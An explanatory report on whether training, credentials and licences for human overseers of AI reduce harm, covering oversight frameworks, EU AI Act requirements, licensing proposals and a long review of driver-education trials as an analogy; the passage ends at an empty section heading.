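# Does training and certifying human overseers improve AI oversight?

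## What does it mean to train and certify someone who oversees AI?

Human oversight of AI means assigning people, called overseers, to monitor an AI system or review its output, with the power to correct, override or stop it. Overseers include radiologists who check automated readings of scans, bank staff who review credit scores and recruiters who look over a machine's ranking of applicants. Governments increasingly rely on them. Argentina, Bahrain, South Africa and Uganda already require some human involvement in AI-driven decisions, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), and the European Union's AI Act also requires the overseers of risky systems to be competent and trained. Some proposals would require overseers to hold a licence. These laws and proposals all rest on the assumption that trained or certified overseers let fewer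 harmful AI errors through.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the case of a radiologist in an emergency department to break oversight into steps. An AI tool analyses head CT scans, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability that the patient has bleeding inside the skull. The radiologist has to notice that an output is wrong, judge how much danger the mistake poses to the patient, decide whether to override the tool, and then intervene by changing the report. A clinical safety officer looks for patterns across many cases, and a committee can restrict the tool to certain groups of patients. This slower work is also oversight, but most laws and proposals about trained overseers focus on people in the radiologist's position, who must decide on the spot what to do about a single output.

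The framework grew out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight effective by "the reduced likelihood of occurrence and severity of harms" from the system, not by how attentive overseers are or how often they override it. Their definition covers three levels of ambition: taking over when the AI fails, catching its errors, and (hardest) correcting wrong outputs and trusting right ones well enough that human and machine together outperform either alone.

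*Challenges of Human Oversight*, the seminar's report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, lists four conditions an overseer must satisfy to meet that definition: epistemic access (the overseer can find out what matters about the situation), causal power over the system, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Training bears most directly on epistemic access. A course can teach the radiologist where the tool tends to go wrong, but it cannot show them an image that the software hides, give them more time in a shift, or give them the authority to overrule a result that a department head trusts. Gaube and colleagues treat training as one human factor among several, alongside technical factors such as the interface and organisational ones such as time and clear responsibilities.

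### From a course to fewer harms

Training here means instruction or practice meant to make a person better at oversight. A credential is proof, such as a certificate, that a person completed a course or passed a test. A hospital can train its radiologists without issuing certificates, and a professional body can certify someone who learned everything on the job. A licence is the only kind of credential that the law requires a person to have before doing the activity.

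The distinction between training, credentials and licences matters because each could improve oversight in a different way. Training works only if it changes the person. A credential could help even if the course taught nothing, as long as the test screened out people who were bad at the task. A licence can also be revoked, which gives its holder a reason to stay careful. If certified overseers perform better than uncertified ones, that alone does not show which of these explains the difference, or whether any of them does.

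All the routes involve some part of the same chain, in which a course produces knowledge, knowledge supports skill, skill shows up as behaviour on the job, and that behaviour leads to fewer harmful outcomes. Suppose the haemorrhage tool often misses thin bleeds close to the skull. If the radiologist can state this fact in a quiz after a two-hour module, that is knowledge. Finding such bleeds in test scans that the tool has marked as clear is a skill. Finding them on the job at three in the morning, with forty scans waiting, is behaviour. The outcome is that a patient gets surgery in time.

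Evidence for one link does not establish the next. The radiologist may know the weakness and still miss the bleed, or spot it in a test and miss it under pressure. Even good behaviour may not reduce harm if a colleague would have caught the same mistakes later, or if unnecessary overrides injure as many patients as the necessary ones save. Managers who feel reassured by certificates may also send more cases through the AI. This increases exposure, the amount of the risky activity that takes place, so total harm can rise even though the error rate per case has fallen. Driver education, which researchers have evaluated in large trials by its effect on crashes, is the classic place to look for these failures.

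A credential certifies only what its test measures. A certificate of attendance shows that someone attended the course, a multiple-choice exam tests knowledge, and a simulation with realistic cases tests skill. No exam taken on a single day shows how an overseer will behave months later.

### Counting what an overseer catches

The weakness that lawmakers mention most often is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice, or to miss what the automation missed, despite other evidence that should have prevented the error. The radiologist shows it by signing off a wrong haemorrhage alert although the scan looks normal, or by overlooking a visible bleed because the tool raised no alert. If the scan contains no sign of the bleed, missing it is not automation bias, and no training would have helped.

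Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person gathers clues until they seem strong enough to justify stepping in. Two rates describe the overseer's performance. The detection rate is the share of the AI's errors that the overseer catches, and the false alarm rate is the share of the AI's correct outputs that the overseer rejects.

Suppose an AI tool reads 1,000 scans and gets 50 wrong. A radiologist catches 30 of the 50 errors and wrongly rejects 19 of the 950 correct readings, for a detection rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 2%. After a course that emphasizes the dangers of trusting AI, the radiologist catches 45 errors but wrongly rejects 190 correct readings, which raises the detection rate to 90% and the false alarm rate to 20%. The tool alone would have produced 50 wrong reports. If every wrongful rejection leads to a wrong report, the radiologist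 would have produced 39 before the course (20 missed errors plus 19 false alarms) and 195 after it (5 missed errors plus 190 false alarms).

The course in this example made trainees more suspicious of the AI but no better at telling when it was wrong. That may still be worthwhile, since a missed brain bleed may do far more harm than an unnecessary second scan. But if a study reports only the detection rate, readers can't tell whether overseers became better at judging the AI's output or just rejected more of it, because an overseer who rejected everything would have a detection rate of 100%.

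Calculating either rate requires knowing which outputs were wrong. In medicine, a later test or operation may show this. Otherwise, an organisation can use seeded errors, which are known errors it places among ordinary cases to see whether overseers catch them.

### How a study could show that training works

Self-selection biases evaluations that compare people who took a course with people who did not, because those who choose training already differ from those who do not. Radiologists may sign up for a course because they are conscientious, for example, and conscientious radiologists would have caught more errors than their colleagues even without it.

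A randomised trial deals with the problem by assigning people to groups at random. If 400 radiologists take part, for example, 200 might take a course while the other 200 carry on as usual. With groups of that size, careful and careless people should be spread roughly evenly, so a later difference between the groups probably comes from the course.

People do not always follow their random assignment. Suppose each group has 120 careful radiologists, who catch 70% of errors, and 80 less careful ones, who catch 50%. Suppose also that the course has no effect and only the careful radiologists finish it. An evaluator who compares the 120 finishers with the whole untrained group will find 70% against 62%, an apparent gain of eight percentage points. Intention-to-treat analysis avoids this error by comparing everyone assigned to each group, whether or not they completed the training. Here both groups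 catch 62% of errors, so the evaluator correctly finds no gain.

When a course works but many people skip it, the intention-to-treat result understates the benefit to those who attend. That lower figure is still the useful one for an employer who can offer training but can't enforce attendance, though it may be too pessimistic for a legislator who plans to require it.

### What European law asks of overseers

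The AI Act is the most detailed attempt to write oversight into general law. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. It divides those duties between providers, who develop the systems, and deployers, the organisations that use them.

Article 14 concerns the provider. In the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14*, providers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

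- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

A course could contribute to understanding, awareness and interpretation, but it contributes little to the stop button. Awareness of automation bias comes early in the chain from course to outcome because it is a kind of knowledge, and a radiologist can be aware of the bias and still sign the wrong report. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the Act's clause on this bias, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes.

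Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Adding a second person could also make each feel less responsible, a risk Gaube and colleagues identified when they worked through a hiring case with two designated overseers.

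Article 26(2), in the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. It lists competence and training separately, which suggests that completing a course does not by itself prove competence. The Article sets no syllabus, number of hours or pass mark, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody explains how to meet the requirement or who the overseer is, and that many companies simply use someone they already had. The Commission's forthcoming guidelines on high-risk systems must now also cover Article 26, which should give deployers some help with how to meet the requirement.

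Article 4 concerns AI literacy, which is general knowledge of what AI systems can do, how they fail and how to use them. It applies to providers and deployers of all kinds of AI systems, and covers all staff who operate or use them. According to Cabral (2025), staff in general need to know about their organisation's AI systems in outline, whereas an overseer under Article 26(2) needs deeper, specialised knowledge of the particular system they supervise. A company-wide webinar on chatbots, for example, does not teach a radiologist about thin bleeds near the skull.

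The literacy duty has also become weaker. The original wording, preserved on the European Commission's page on *Article 4*, required organisations to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced this in July 2026. Organisations must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but they need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. The legislators explained that a stringent duty would not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. Even before the change, guidance on the website of AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, told employers that Article 4 did not oblige them to measure what their employees know.

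The Omnibus postponed Articles 14 and 26(2) without changing their wording. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which sets out all the amendments, the high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices such as the haemorrhage tool, they apply from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market when the duties take effect are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Commission may also limit how Article 14 applies to products covered by EU safety law if that law protects people at least as well. It cannot limit Article 26 in this way, so the hospital would still have to choose competent overseers.

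None of the three Articles requires an overseer to hold a certificate. An employer who wants to show compliance will need other evidence, and it is unsettled whether that should be a completed checklist or measured performance.

### Licences and certificates on offer

*The AI Driver's Licence*, a policy proposal published online, goes further than the Act. It would forbid people to use advanced AI systems without a licence, and suggests using the AI Act's high-risk category to determine which systems require one. An international body such as the standards organisation ISO would set the requirements, independent organisations would issue the licences, and governments would conduct audits and punish violations. Deployers would have to check that their users were licensed. Applicants would take an online course and pass an online test, at low cost and in roughly 5 to 12 hours. The licence would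 be permanent unless new models made further training necessary.

Unlike a driving licence, the AI licence has no practical part. By the proposal's own comparison, a British driving licence takes three to six months and about $2,000, and includes hours of practice and a practical exam. Of the schemes in that comparison, the AI licence most resembles a five-hour online certificate in research ethics, which the proposal presents as a promising model. The licence is also meant mainly to address malicious use, along with accidents inside organisations, rather than to improve oversight, and a person who intends harm can pass an ethics test. Nothing in the plan tests whether holders can tell a wrong output from a right one. The proposal also expects the cheapest and most convenient licences to win the market, which would help uptake but discourage providers from setting a hard test.

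Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has focused on a neighbouring profession. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) concerns outside firms that evaluate whether AI systems are trustworthy. These firms are part of an assurance market that the department estimated at over 524 companies and about £1 billion in 2024. Professional certification in that market would cover the assessor who examines the haemorrhage tool and issues an opinion on it, but not the radiologist who works with it every night.

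Credentials in AI literacy are easy to get. Intelego's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a free set of ten courses, about 13 hours in all, with a PDF certificate for anyone who scores at least 80% on the assessment. The company presents the certificate as documented proof of AI literacy under Article 4 but says it is not an accredited industry certificate. The site has no user accounts and stores no personal data on its server, so an employer has little to check the PDF against. The British government backs a digital badge for short courses in workplace AI skills. For specialists, the privacy association IAPP certifies AI governance professionals and Stanford offers a graduate certificate in artificial intelligence, but none of the credentials described here is for overseeing a particular system.

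*An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (Velasco, Pal and Schneider, 2026) comes closest to describing a certification for overseers. It sorts workers into three tiers and reserves the highest for people who operate or oversee high-risk systems. They would undergo a documented assessment of their competence on the specific system, covering malfunction, drift, bias and when to override. The employer would review the assessment at least once a year or whenever the system changed, so the scheme would be almost the opposite of a permanent licence to use any advanced AI.

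Yet Velasco and colleagues advise against certification for now. They found no published evidence that any AI literacy programme, public or private, achieves what the original Article 4 required, and they note that the existing validated tests of AI literacy were designed for students and the general public. The Commission doesn't require a certificate or accept a finished course as evidence of compliance, so training providers have good reason to make their courses look compliant but little reason to check whether anyone learns from them. Velasco and colleagues argue that issuing certificates under these conditions would make untested courses look rigorous.

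## Did driver education reduce crashes?

Driver education combines classroom teaching with practice behind the wheel, usually for teenagers who do not yet have a licence. Like the proposed courses for AI overseers, it is short and often leads to a credential that allows people to do something risky, and its supporters expect trained people to make fewer dangerous mistakes. Its effect on actual harm is easier to measure because police and insurers record crashes.

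At a national conference in 1949, American educators agreed on a standard driver education course of 30 hours in the classroom and 6 hours behind the wheel. High school enrolment grew from about 200,000 students in 1947 to about 1.3 million in 1967, according to *Feasibility Study on Evaluating Driver Education Curriculum* (Williams, Preusser and Ledingham, 2009). In 1966 Congress named driver education a major defence against crashes and offered the states matching funds. Most of the evidence published by then supported driver education.

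### Why the early studies looked favourable

In 1964 Allgaier reviewed 30 studies and reported that students who took driver education had fewer crashes and traffic violations. Many of these studies simply compared teenagers who had chosen to take a course with teenagers who had not. McGuire and Kersh re-examined the 30 studies in 1969 and found gross design errors in every one.

Teenagers who completed driver education differed from other teenagers before the course began. *Crash and Citation Records of Young Drivers with Skid Avoidance Training* (Farmer and Wells, 2015) reports, citing McGuire and Kersh, that graduates were more likely to be girls and to come from richer families, and that they later drove fewer miles. When another team adjusted for intelligence and social class in 1966, the difference in collisions between graduates and other teenagers disappeared. Such adjustments can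 never be complete, because school files record sex and grades but not how careful a person is.

Insurers had less reason to worry about whether the course itself made drivers safer. Allstate began offering cheaper premiums to teenage graduates in 1952. The discount made commercial sense even if the course taught nothing, because the teenagers who signed up were already safer customers and the certificate identified them.

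By the late 1960s, reviewers at New York University could find no clear proof that driver education did or did not improve driving. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal road safety agency, decided to pay for a trial large enough to settle the question.

### The DeKalb County trial

The researchers listed more than 1,700 things that drivers do and asked safety experts to rate how much each one mattered for safety. They built the Safe Performance Curriculum, the most ambitious driver education course of its time, around the behaviours with high or moderate ratings. It took just over 70 hours: 32 in the classroom, 16 on simulators, 16 on a closed driving range, 3 on avoiding collisions and only 3.3 on public roads, including 20 minutes at night (Lonero and Mayhew, 2010, *Review of the Literature on Driver Education Evaluation*).

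The trial took place in DeKalb County, Georgia, in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and cost more than $4 million. It enrolled 16,338 high school students. The researchers sorted them by sex, grades and social background, then assigned them at random: 5,464 to the full course, 5,430 to a minimal course covering what the licence test required, and 5,444 to no course. Instructors recruited from around the country taught both courses, so differences between teachers would not affect the comparison, and the students trained at four purpose-built centres.

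Two features of the design made effects harder to detect. Only students who wanted a licence as soon as possible could take part, which excluded the teenagers most likely to start driving early because of a course. The control group also had some training, since parents and private driving schools were free to teach its members. Many of their families resented losing the course and its insurance discount, so the organisers offered control students the same discount if they passed a special road test. Some probably practised for the test, but nobody adequately recorded how many did or how much they practised.

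Williams and colleagues describe the minimal course as about 20 hours of classroom, range and simulator work plus one hour on the road, but Lonero and Mayhew describe it as close to the standard high school course. If Lonero and Mayhew are right, the trial tested ordinary driver education as well as an improved version.

Students who took the full course did better than the others on a road test, so the course did teach them to drive. *School-based driver education for the prevention of traffic crashes* (Roberts and Kwan, 2001), a Cochrane Collaboration review of trials, combined the two trained groups to compare crashes. Over two to four years, 27.5% of the students assigned to a course had at least one crash as a driver, compared with 26.7% of those assigned to none. The ratio is 1.03, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.98 to 1.09, so the data are compatible with anything from roughly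 a 2% reduction in the share of students who crashed to a 9% increase.

The trial's own final report, *Evaluation of safe performance secondary school driver education curriculum demonstration project*, was more positive. In it, Stock, Weaver and colleagues (1983) reported that students from both courses had significantly fewer crashes and violations than the control group during their first six months of licensed driving.

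### Two ways to count

The Cochrane figures are crashes per student assigned (an intention-to-treat analysis), while the favourable result is crashes per licensed driver. A course can affect total crashes by changing how safely new drivers drive, and by changing how many teenagers drive and how soon they start. The rate per licensed driver leaves out the second effect.

In DeKalb, 87.3% of the students assigned to a course got a licence, compared with 84.3% of the control group. As a rough check, dividing the number of students who crashed by the number with licences gives 31.5% for the trained groups and 31.7% for the controls. The extra licences are enough to account for the slightly higher share of trained students who crashed over the whole follow-up.

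The dispute is about the first months, when new drivers crash most. *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2025), the protocol for a new trial called DRIVER, cites a reanalysis of the DeKalb data that found 13.1% fewer crashes in the first six months after licensing, and describes it as the most rigorous. An earlier paper by the same group traces that figure to a 2011 article by the traffic safety researcher Raymond Peck. But in *Effectiveness of Novice Driver Education* (1996), Peck had concluded that the DeKalb training brought no safety benefit and increased teenage crashes by promoting earlier licensing. The two findings are compatible, because a course can make each new driver somewhat safer and still put enough extra drivers on the road to cancel the gain.

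If crashes per unit of licensed driving fall by 13.1%, an increase of about 15% in licensed driving would return total crashes to their old level. Each unit of driving produces 0.869 times as many crashes as before, and 1/0.869 is about 1.15.

The number of licence holders in DeKalb rose by much less, about 3.6%. If nothing else had changed, the trained groups should have had around 10% fewer early crashes per student (0.869 × 1.036 = 0.90). But Lund, Williams and Zador reanalysed the data in 1986 and found no sign of fewer crashes per student, even in the first six months after students reached licensing age. They concluded that students assigned to the full course had a significantly higher risk of crashing than the controls.

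Timing could explain the mismatch. Suppose that trained students get their licences on the first possible day and untrained students one month later. In the first six months of eligibility, trained students are licensed for six months and untrained students for five. With a 13.1% lower crash rate, a trained student's total risk equals 5.2 months of driving at the untrained rate (6 × 0.869), slightly more than the untrained student's five. Two reviewers, Mayhew and Simpson, estimated roughly this delay from DeKalb and other studies. They also concluded that students who got their licences early drove less in the following months, which would offset part of the added risk from earlier licensing.

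Williams and colleagues go further and reject the comparison per licensed driver. (Allan Williams also co-wrote the 1986 reanalysis, so the 2009 report is partly a defence of his own earlier work.) Their main objection is that random assignment made the three groups of students comparable, but the students then decided whether and when to get a licence, so the licensed drivers in each group were self-selected. According to the original DeKalb report, licensed drivers in the control group also drove more than those in the trained groups. Teenagers who got a licence because a course made it easy may have had little need to drive, and driving less would lower their crash rate regardless of what the course taught them.

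The minimal course's results also make it harder to credit the training with reducing crashes. After six months, its students had almost the same crash rate per licensed driver as students of the full course, and in some analyses they did better. The full course included three times as much instruction, so it should have prevented more crashes if instruction was preventing them.

These objections weaken the 13.1% figure without disproving it. Extra licence holders alone cannot explain it. Even if none of them crashed, a pool of drivers 3.6% larger would lower the average crash rate by only about 3.5%. The rest would have to come from lower mileage, the timing of licences, chance or a real effect of the training. The trial did not measure driving closely enough to separate these.

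Whether to count crashes per student or per driver depends on the decision. A county deciding whether to offer a course needs the count per student, because the course will bring extra driving as well as extra skill. A parent whose child will start driving on a fixed date would rather know the effect on a given driver. Some supporters of driver education add that it is unfair to blame a course for crashes that result from earlier licences, since society has already decided that teenagers may drive at 16 and mobility has value. Mayhew and Simpson answered that legislators let course graduates drive early because they expect the course to make them safer, and that this reason no longer holds if it doesn't.

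Later follow-ups of the DeKalb students did not strengthen the case for the full course. One group of researchers tracked driving records for six years and found about 6% fewer crashes among students of the minimal course than among the controls, and a smaller benefit or none from the full course. In 1990, Davis found no difference between the three groups after the first year and questioned the statistical methods in some of the earlier analyses. With so many comparisons across groups and periods, an isolated favourable result could easily be due to chance.

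NHTSA dropped driver education from its list of priority programmes, and federal funding shrank. In New Jersey, the share of schools offering it fell from 96% to 40% between 1976 and 1986. It is unclear how much of the national decline was due to DeKalb, because many schools were cutting their budgets anyway.

### Trials in other countries

Roberts and Kwan found only two other randomised trials that compared school-based driver education with none. In Melbourne, Australia, and the surrounding area, researchers assigned 779 young men with learner permits to one of three short courses or to no formal training. In New Zealand, 848 secondary school students entered a ballot for a course with eight hours of driving, eight hours of watching another student drive and ten lectures. The table shows the share of students who crashed, counting only those the reviewers could include.

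| Trial | Students analysed | Crashed, trained | Crashed, untrained | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeKalb County | 16,338 | 27.5% | 26.7% | 1.03 (0.98 to 1.09) |
| Australia | 742 | 42% | 42% | 1.01 (0.83 to 1.23) |
| New Zealand | 788 | 16% | 14.5% | 1.10 (0.76 to 1.59) |
| All three | 17,868 | 27.7% | 26.8% | 1.03 (0.98 to 1.08) |

DeKalb supplies 92% of the weight in the combined estimate, so the estimate is not strong evidence that results agree across the three countries. The two smaller trials could have missed a reduction in crashes of 15% or more. They are more informative about earlier steps, such as what students learned and how soon they got their licences. The Australian courses improved knowledge of traffic law and safety but had no visible effect on crashes. In New Zealand, young men with the course got their licences 111 days after they enrolled, compared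 with 300 days for those without it. For young women, the figures were 105 and 415 days.

In a Swedish experiment in the 1990s, Gregersen gave one group of 17-year-olds professional lessons combined with teaching at home, while another group learned only from family or friends. The group with lessons reported more crashes than the other in the first year and fewer in the second, with no difference over the two years. Gregersen suspected that the drivers who took lessons had too much to think about at first. Roberts and Kwan left the study out of their review because assignment was not fully random. In some small villages, every participant went into the group with lessons so that those taking lessons would live near a driving school.

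A Norwegian meta-analysis of 16 studies of varying quality, by Elvik and Vaa, indicated that course graduates had about 2% fewer crashes per driver. In the experiments alone, there was no difference per driver, and graduates had 11% more crashes per kilometre. The apparent benefit disappeared as the designs became stronger, which fits the history of the early American studies. In a later survey of state programmes, NHTSA also noted that better-controlled studies had failed to show fewer crashes and that some showed more.

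Courses for people who already have a licence have a similar record. *Is driver education contributing towards road safety?* (Akbari, Lankarani and colleagues, 2021) reviews seven systematic reviews. The largest relevant meta-analysis among them covered 21 randomised trials of remedial and advanced courses. The crash ratio was 0.98 (interval 0.96 to 1.01), and the ratio for traffic offences was 0.96 (interval 0.94 to 0.98). These courses may prevent a few crashes, but a reduction of more than about 4% is unlikely. Across the seven reviews, Akbari and colleagues found improvements in knowledge, self-rated ability and driving performance, but no convincing reduction in crashes or injuries.

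Roberts and Kwan had anticipated this pattern. In their review, they did not count better driving skills as a success, because nobody had shown that better skills lead to fewer crashes.

### How a course can lead to earlier driving

The best-documented reason why driver education has not reduced crashes as much as hoped is that it leads some teenagers to get licences earlier. Researchers have been able to observe this after several changes in the law. Before the 1980s, Quebec required only drivers under 18 to take a course, so some teenagers waited until 18 to avoid paying for one. Extending the requirement to all new drivers removed this reason to wait. More 16- and 17-year-olds, mainly girls, got licences, and the total number of crashes rose.

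Louisiana made the opposite change in 1993, when it began requiring a 26-hour course, costing several hundred dollars, for anyone who wanted a licence at 15. Those who waited until 16 needed only 6 hours. The number of 15-year-olds with licences fell by about a third and crashes per 15-year-old fell by 11 to 20%, but crashes per licensed 15-year-old rose. The course reduced crashes because its length and price discouraged 15-year-olds from getting licences, and a steep fee might have worked as well.

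Another well-known case, from Connecticut, is weaker than its reputation. Nine school boards dropped driver education after the state cut its subsidies, and Robertson (1980) credited the change with far fewer young licence holders and fewer crashes. Lonero and Mayhew point out that the largest declines were among driver education graduates, whose numbers were bound to fall once the courses ended. Among all 16- and 17-year-olds, licences and crashes fell by only 10 to 15%, because most teenagers found another way to learn. Robertson and Zador had earlier compared 27 states for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and linked driver education to early licensing. Peck (1978) criticised that comparison in *IIHS Study on Driver Education* because it relied on correlations between states.

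Because teenage drivers are at high risk, even a small rise in the number with licences can matter. Around 2000 the British government was expanding a programme in which driving examiners gave 50-minute talks to students aged 16 to 18. The talks focused heavily on how to pass the driving test. Roberts and Kwan calculated that if they raised the share of teenagers with licences by 2%, another 27 might be killed or seriously injured each year.

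Some governments let graduates of driver education drive alone sooner. In British Columbia, new drivers who used a course certificate to shorten their learner period had 26% more crashes in their first year of driving alone than those who did not. The gap shrank to 13% after the researcher adjusted for time spent as a learner. Part of the increase seems to have come from the shorter learner period, not from the teaching.

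### Overconfidence and skid training

Earlier licensing cannot explain why courses for licensed drivers do so little to reduce crashes. Elvik and Vaa favoured behavioural adaptation as the explanation, meaning that people take less care when they feel more skilled. Williams and colleagues mention a study in which racing drivers had worse crash records on ordinary roads than other drivers of the same age, sex and mileage.

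After the Nordic countries introduced training on slippery roads, researchers in Norway and Finland found that young drivers who took these advanced courses, particularly young men, were more likely to crash than comparable drivers who had not. They also found favourable results for a Norwegian night-driving course and for older beginners in Finland. One plausible explanation is that skid courses make mature drivers more cautious but convince 18-year-olds that skids are manageable, and perhaps lead them to look for a chance to show it. In a 1996 Swedish experiment, Gregersen found that skid training could raise confidence without raising skill.

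Instructors responded by redesigning the courses. Newer versions let students lose control at low speed so that they discover how little they can do about it and learn to slow down. Farmer and Wells tested one such course in Maryland. It lasted 90 minutes, cost $225, and used a car with a hydraulic frame that could lift the wheels and reduce their grip at 10 to 20 miles per hour.

The researchers offered the skid course free to 1,481 teenagers, chosen at random from 2,976 who had just finished basic driver education. Only 234 (15.8%) completed it. Over roughly the next two years, the group offered the course had 8.7 police-reported crashes per 100,000 days, compared with 8.6 in the other group, a ratio of 1.01 (interval 0.76 to 1.34).

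Teenagers who were offered the free course did no better as a group than the control group. Among them, those who took the course had 6.7 crashes per 100,000 days, 26% fewer than the 9.1 among those who turned it down. Comparing only these two groups would have been misleading, because the difference may reflect who accepted the offer more than what they learned.

Few of the people offered the course took it, which limits what we can learn from the trial about the course's effect. Even if the course had halved the crash rate of everyone who attended, the rate for the whole group would have fallen by only about 8%, far too little to detect with 200 crashes. Farmer and Wells accept that the course may have helped the few who took it, and can conclude only that offering it made no measurable difference.

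### What the courses taught, and to whom

Basic courses spend much of their time on how to handle a car, because students need this to pass the licence test. That leaves little time to teach judgement, such as when to slow down or how much distance to keep. Most students enrol to get a licence, so they may not be very interested in safety. After the course, their driving depends on friends, moods and habits that an instructor cannot influence. Williams and colleagues compare driver education to short school courses against alcohol, tobacco and other drugs, which have largely failed for similar reasons.

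It is still unclear how much of the problem is skill and how much is attitude. McKnight and McKnight found that non-fatal crashes mostly involved simple mistakes, such as failing to look before a left turn or to watch the car ahead. Better instruction might prevent some of these. In a small study of fatal crashes in Colorado, speeding was almost twice as common among young drivers as among mature ones, and reckless driving was nearly five times as common. A course that prevented minor collisions might therefore prevent few deaths.

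The DeKalb benefit vanished after six months. A popular explanation is that the graduates' skills faded, but the data are equally consistent with the control students catching up. New drivers improve quickly through practice, and their crash risk drops within the first few months of driving alone. If so, the course helped its graduates learn some things sooner but gave them no lasting advantage, and a refresher would not have restored the gap.

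Finally, the courses may help a little, but the studies may have been too small to detect the effect. Williams and colleagues calculated that, if 20% of new drivers crash in their first year, a new trial would need 6,200 students per group to detect a 10% reduction and 25,000 to detect a 5% reduction. Small samples could therefore explain the Australian and New Zealand results. They are a less convincing explanation for DeKalb, where the estimate for all students was a slight increase in crashes, although private lessons taken by the control group could have hidden a small benefit.

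### The case for driver education

Denmark has some of the best results. In 1986 it introduced a compulsory course that put much more weight on defensive driving, matched classroom lessons to practice on the road and gradually moved students to harder traffic, including driving at night. Carstensen compared the 11 years around the change and found that crashes fell by 35% among the young drivers affected by it and by 17% among drivers aged 25 to 54. If the younger group would otherwise have followed the older one, the reform cut its crashes by about 22%. Carstensen also ruled out a change in how much the young drivers drove as an explanation. However, the new course made licences more expensive, which may have kept some of the youngest and riskiest people off the road, and other changes that affected only the young could also explain part of the fall.

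A 1979 Californian trial also suggests that the design of a course matters. Dreyer and Janke randomly assigned about 2,000 students to practise for the same total time, either partly on an off-road range or only on public roads. The range students had 33% fewer crashes in their first year, even though they did worse on a knowledge test and a simulator. Nobody has explained why. Because every student took a course, the trial cannot show whether either course was better than none.

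More recent support comes from American states with graduated licensing, which gives new drivers full privileges in stages. *Driver education and teen crashes and traffic violations* (Shell, Newman and colleagues, 2015) examined the records of all 151,880 Nebraska teenagers who received a provisional permit between 2003 and 2010. To qualify, a teenager had to complete either an approved course or 50 logged hours of driving with an adult. Both routes led to the same permit at the same minimum age, so taking the course did not let teenagers qualify earlier.

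In the first year, 11.1% of the course group crashed, compared with 12.9% of the log group. The figures for crashes with an injury or death were 2.1% and 2.6%. After adjustment for sex, ethnicity, income, place of residence and age, the log group still had 22% higher odds of a crash in the first year and 14% higher odds in the second. This study was far larger than the DeKalb study and, as Peck argued in 2011, graduated licensing may have removed some of the harm from early licences.

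But Nebraska's teenagers chose for themselves whether to take the course or keep a driving log. Those who took the course were more likely to be girls, white and urban, and they lived in areas with higher incomes. Shell and colleagues had no data on mileage or temperament, but the pattern of offences suggests that temperament played a part. In the second year, the log group had twice the course group's odds of an alcohol-related violation, after adjustment. A course with 20 hours in the classroom could hardly have halved drink-driving more than a year later, but cautious families might well prefer the course and also raise teenagers who drink and drive less.

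The evidence from Oregon is similar. Teenagers who took driver education there had fewer crashes and citations, but taking the course also reduced their required practice with an adult from 100 hours to 50. The comparison is therefore between the course plus 50 hours of practice and 100 hours of practice alone. If the course group really was safer, professional teaching made up for the lost practice. Mayhew and Marcoux, who studied Oregon and the Canadian province of Manitoba, also found that trained teenagers rated their own driving skills significantly higher. They could not tell whether the teenagers were right or overconfident.

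*Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2022) compared the crash rates of new drivers in Ohio by age. Ohio requires applicants under 18 to complete 24 hours of instruction, 8 hours with a professional driving instructor and 50 hours of practice, and to hold a learner's permit for six months. Applicants aged 18 or over don't have to do any of this. Among drivers licensed in 2018, 16-year-olds had 26.0 crashes per 1,000 drivers in the first two months, 17-year-olds had 32.5 and 18-year-olds had 40.6. After adjustment for neighbourhood income, test results and time with a permit, the 16-year-olds' rate was still 27% lower than the 18-year-olds' in the first two months and 19% lower over the first year.

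The youngest drivers did best, although 16-year-olds usually crash most. This result can't be attributed to the training, because fewer than 1% of the older applicants had taken any, so the effects of training and age can hardly be separated. The younger drivers also faced restrictions on when and with whom they could drive, and nobody measured their mileage. Drivers who got their licences at 21 to 24, almost all without a course, had 27.2 crashes per 1,000 in the first two months, nearly as few as the 16-year-olds. People who start driving at 18 may therefore crash more for reasons other than a lack of lessons, for instance because people who could not afford a course at 16 tend to start then.

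Compulsory training does not always coincide with good results either. Georgia, where the DeKalb trial took place, made new rules for driver education in 2005 after a series of fatal teenage crashes. More than 85,000 students completed a course in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Driver Education* (2024). Streetsblog USA's *Does Driver’s Ed Really Make Roads Safer?* (2025) reports that the state's auditors found the programme was not producing safer drivers and did not align with national standards.

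### A new randomised trial

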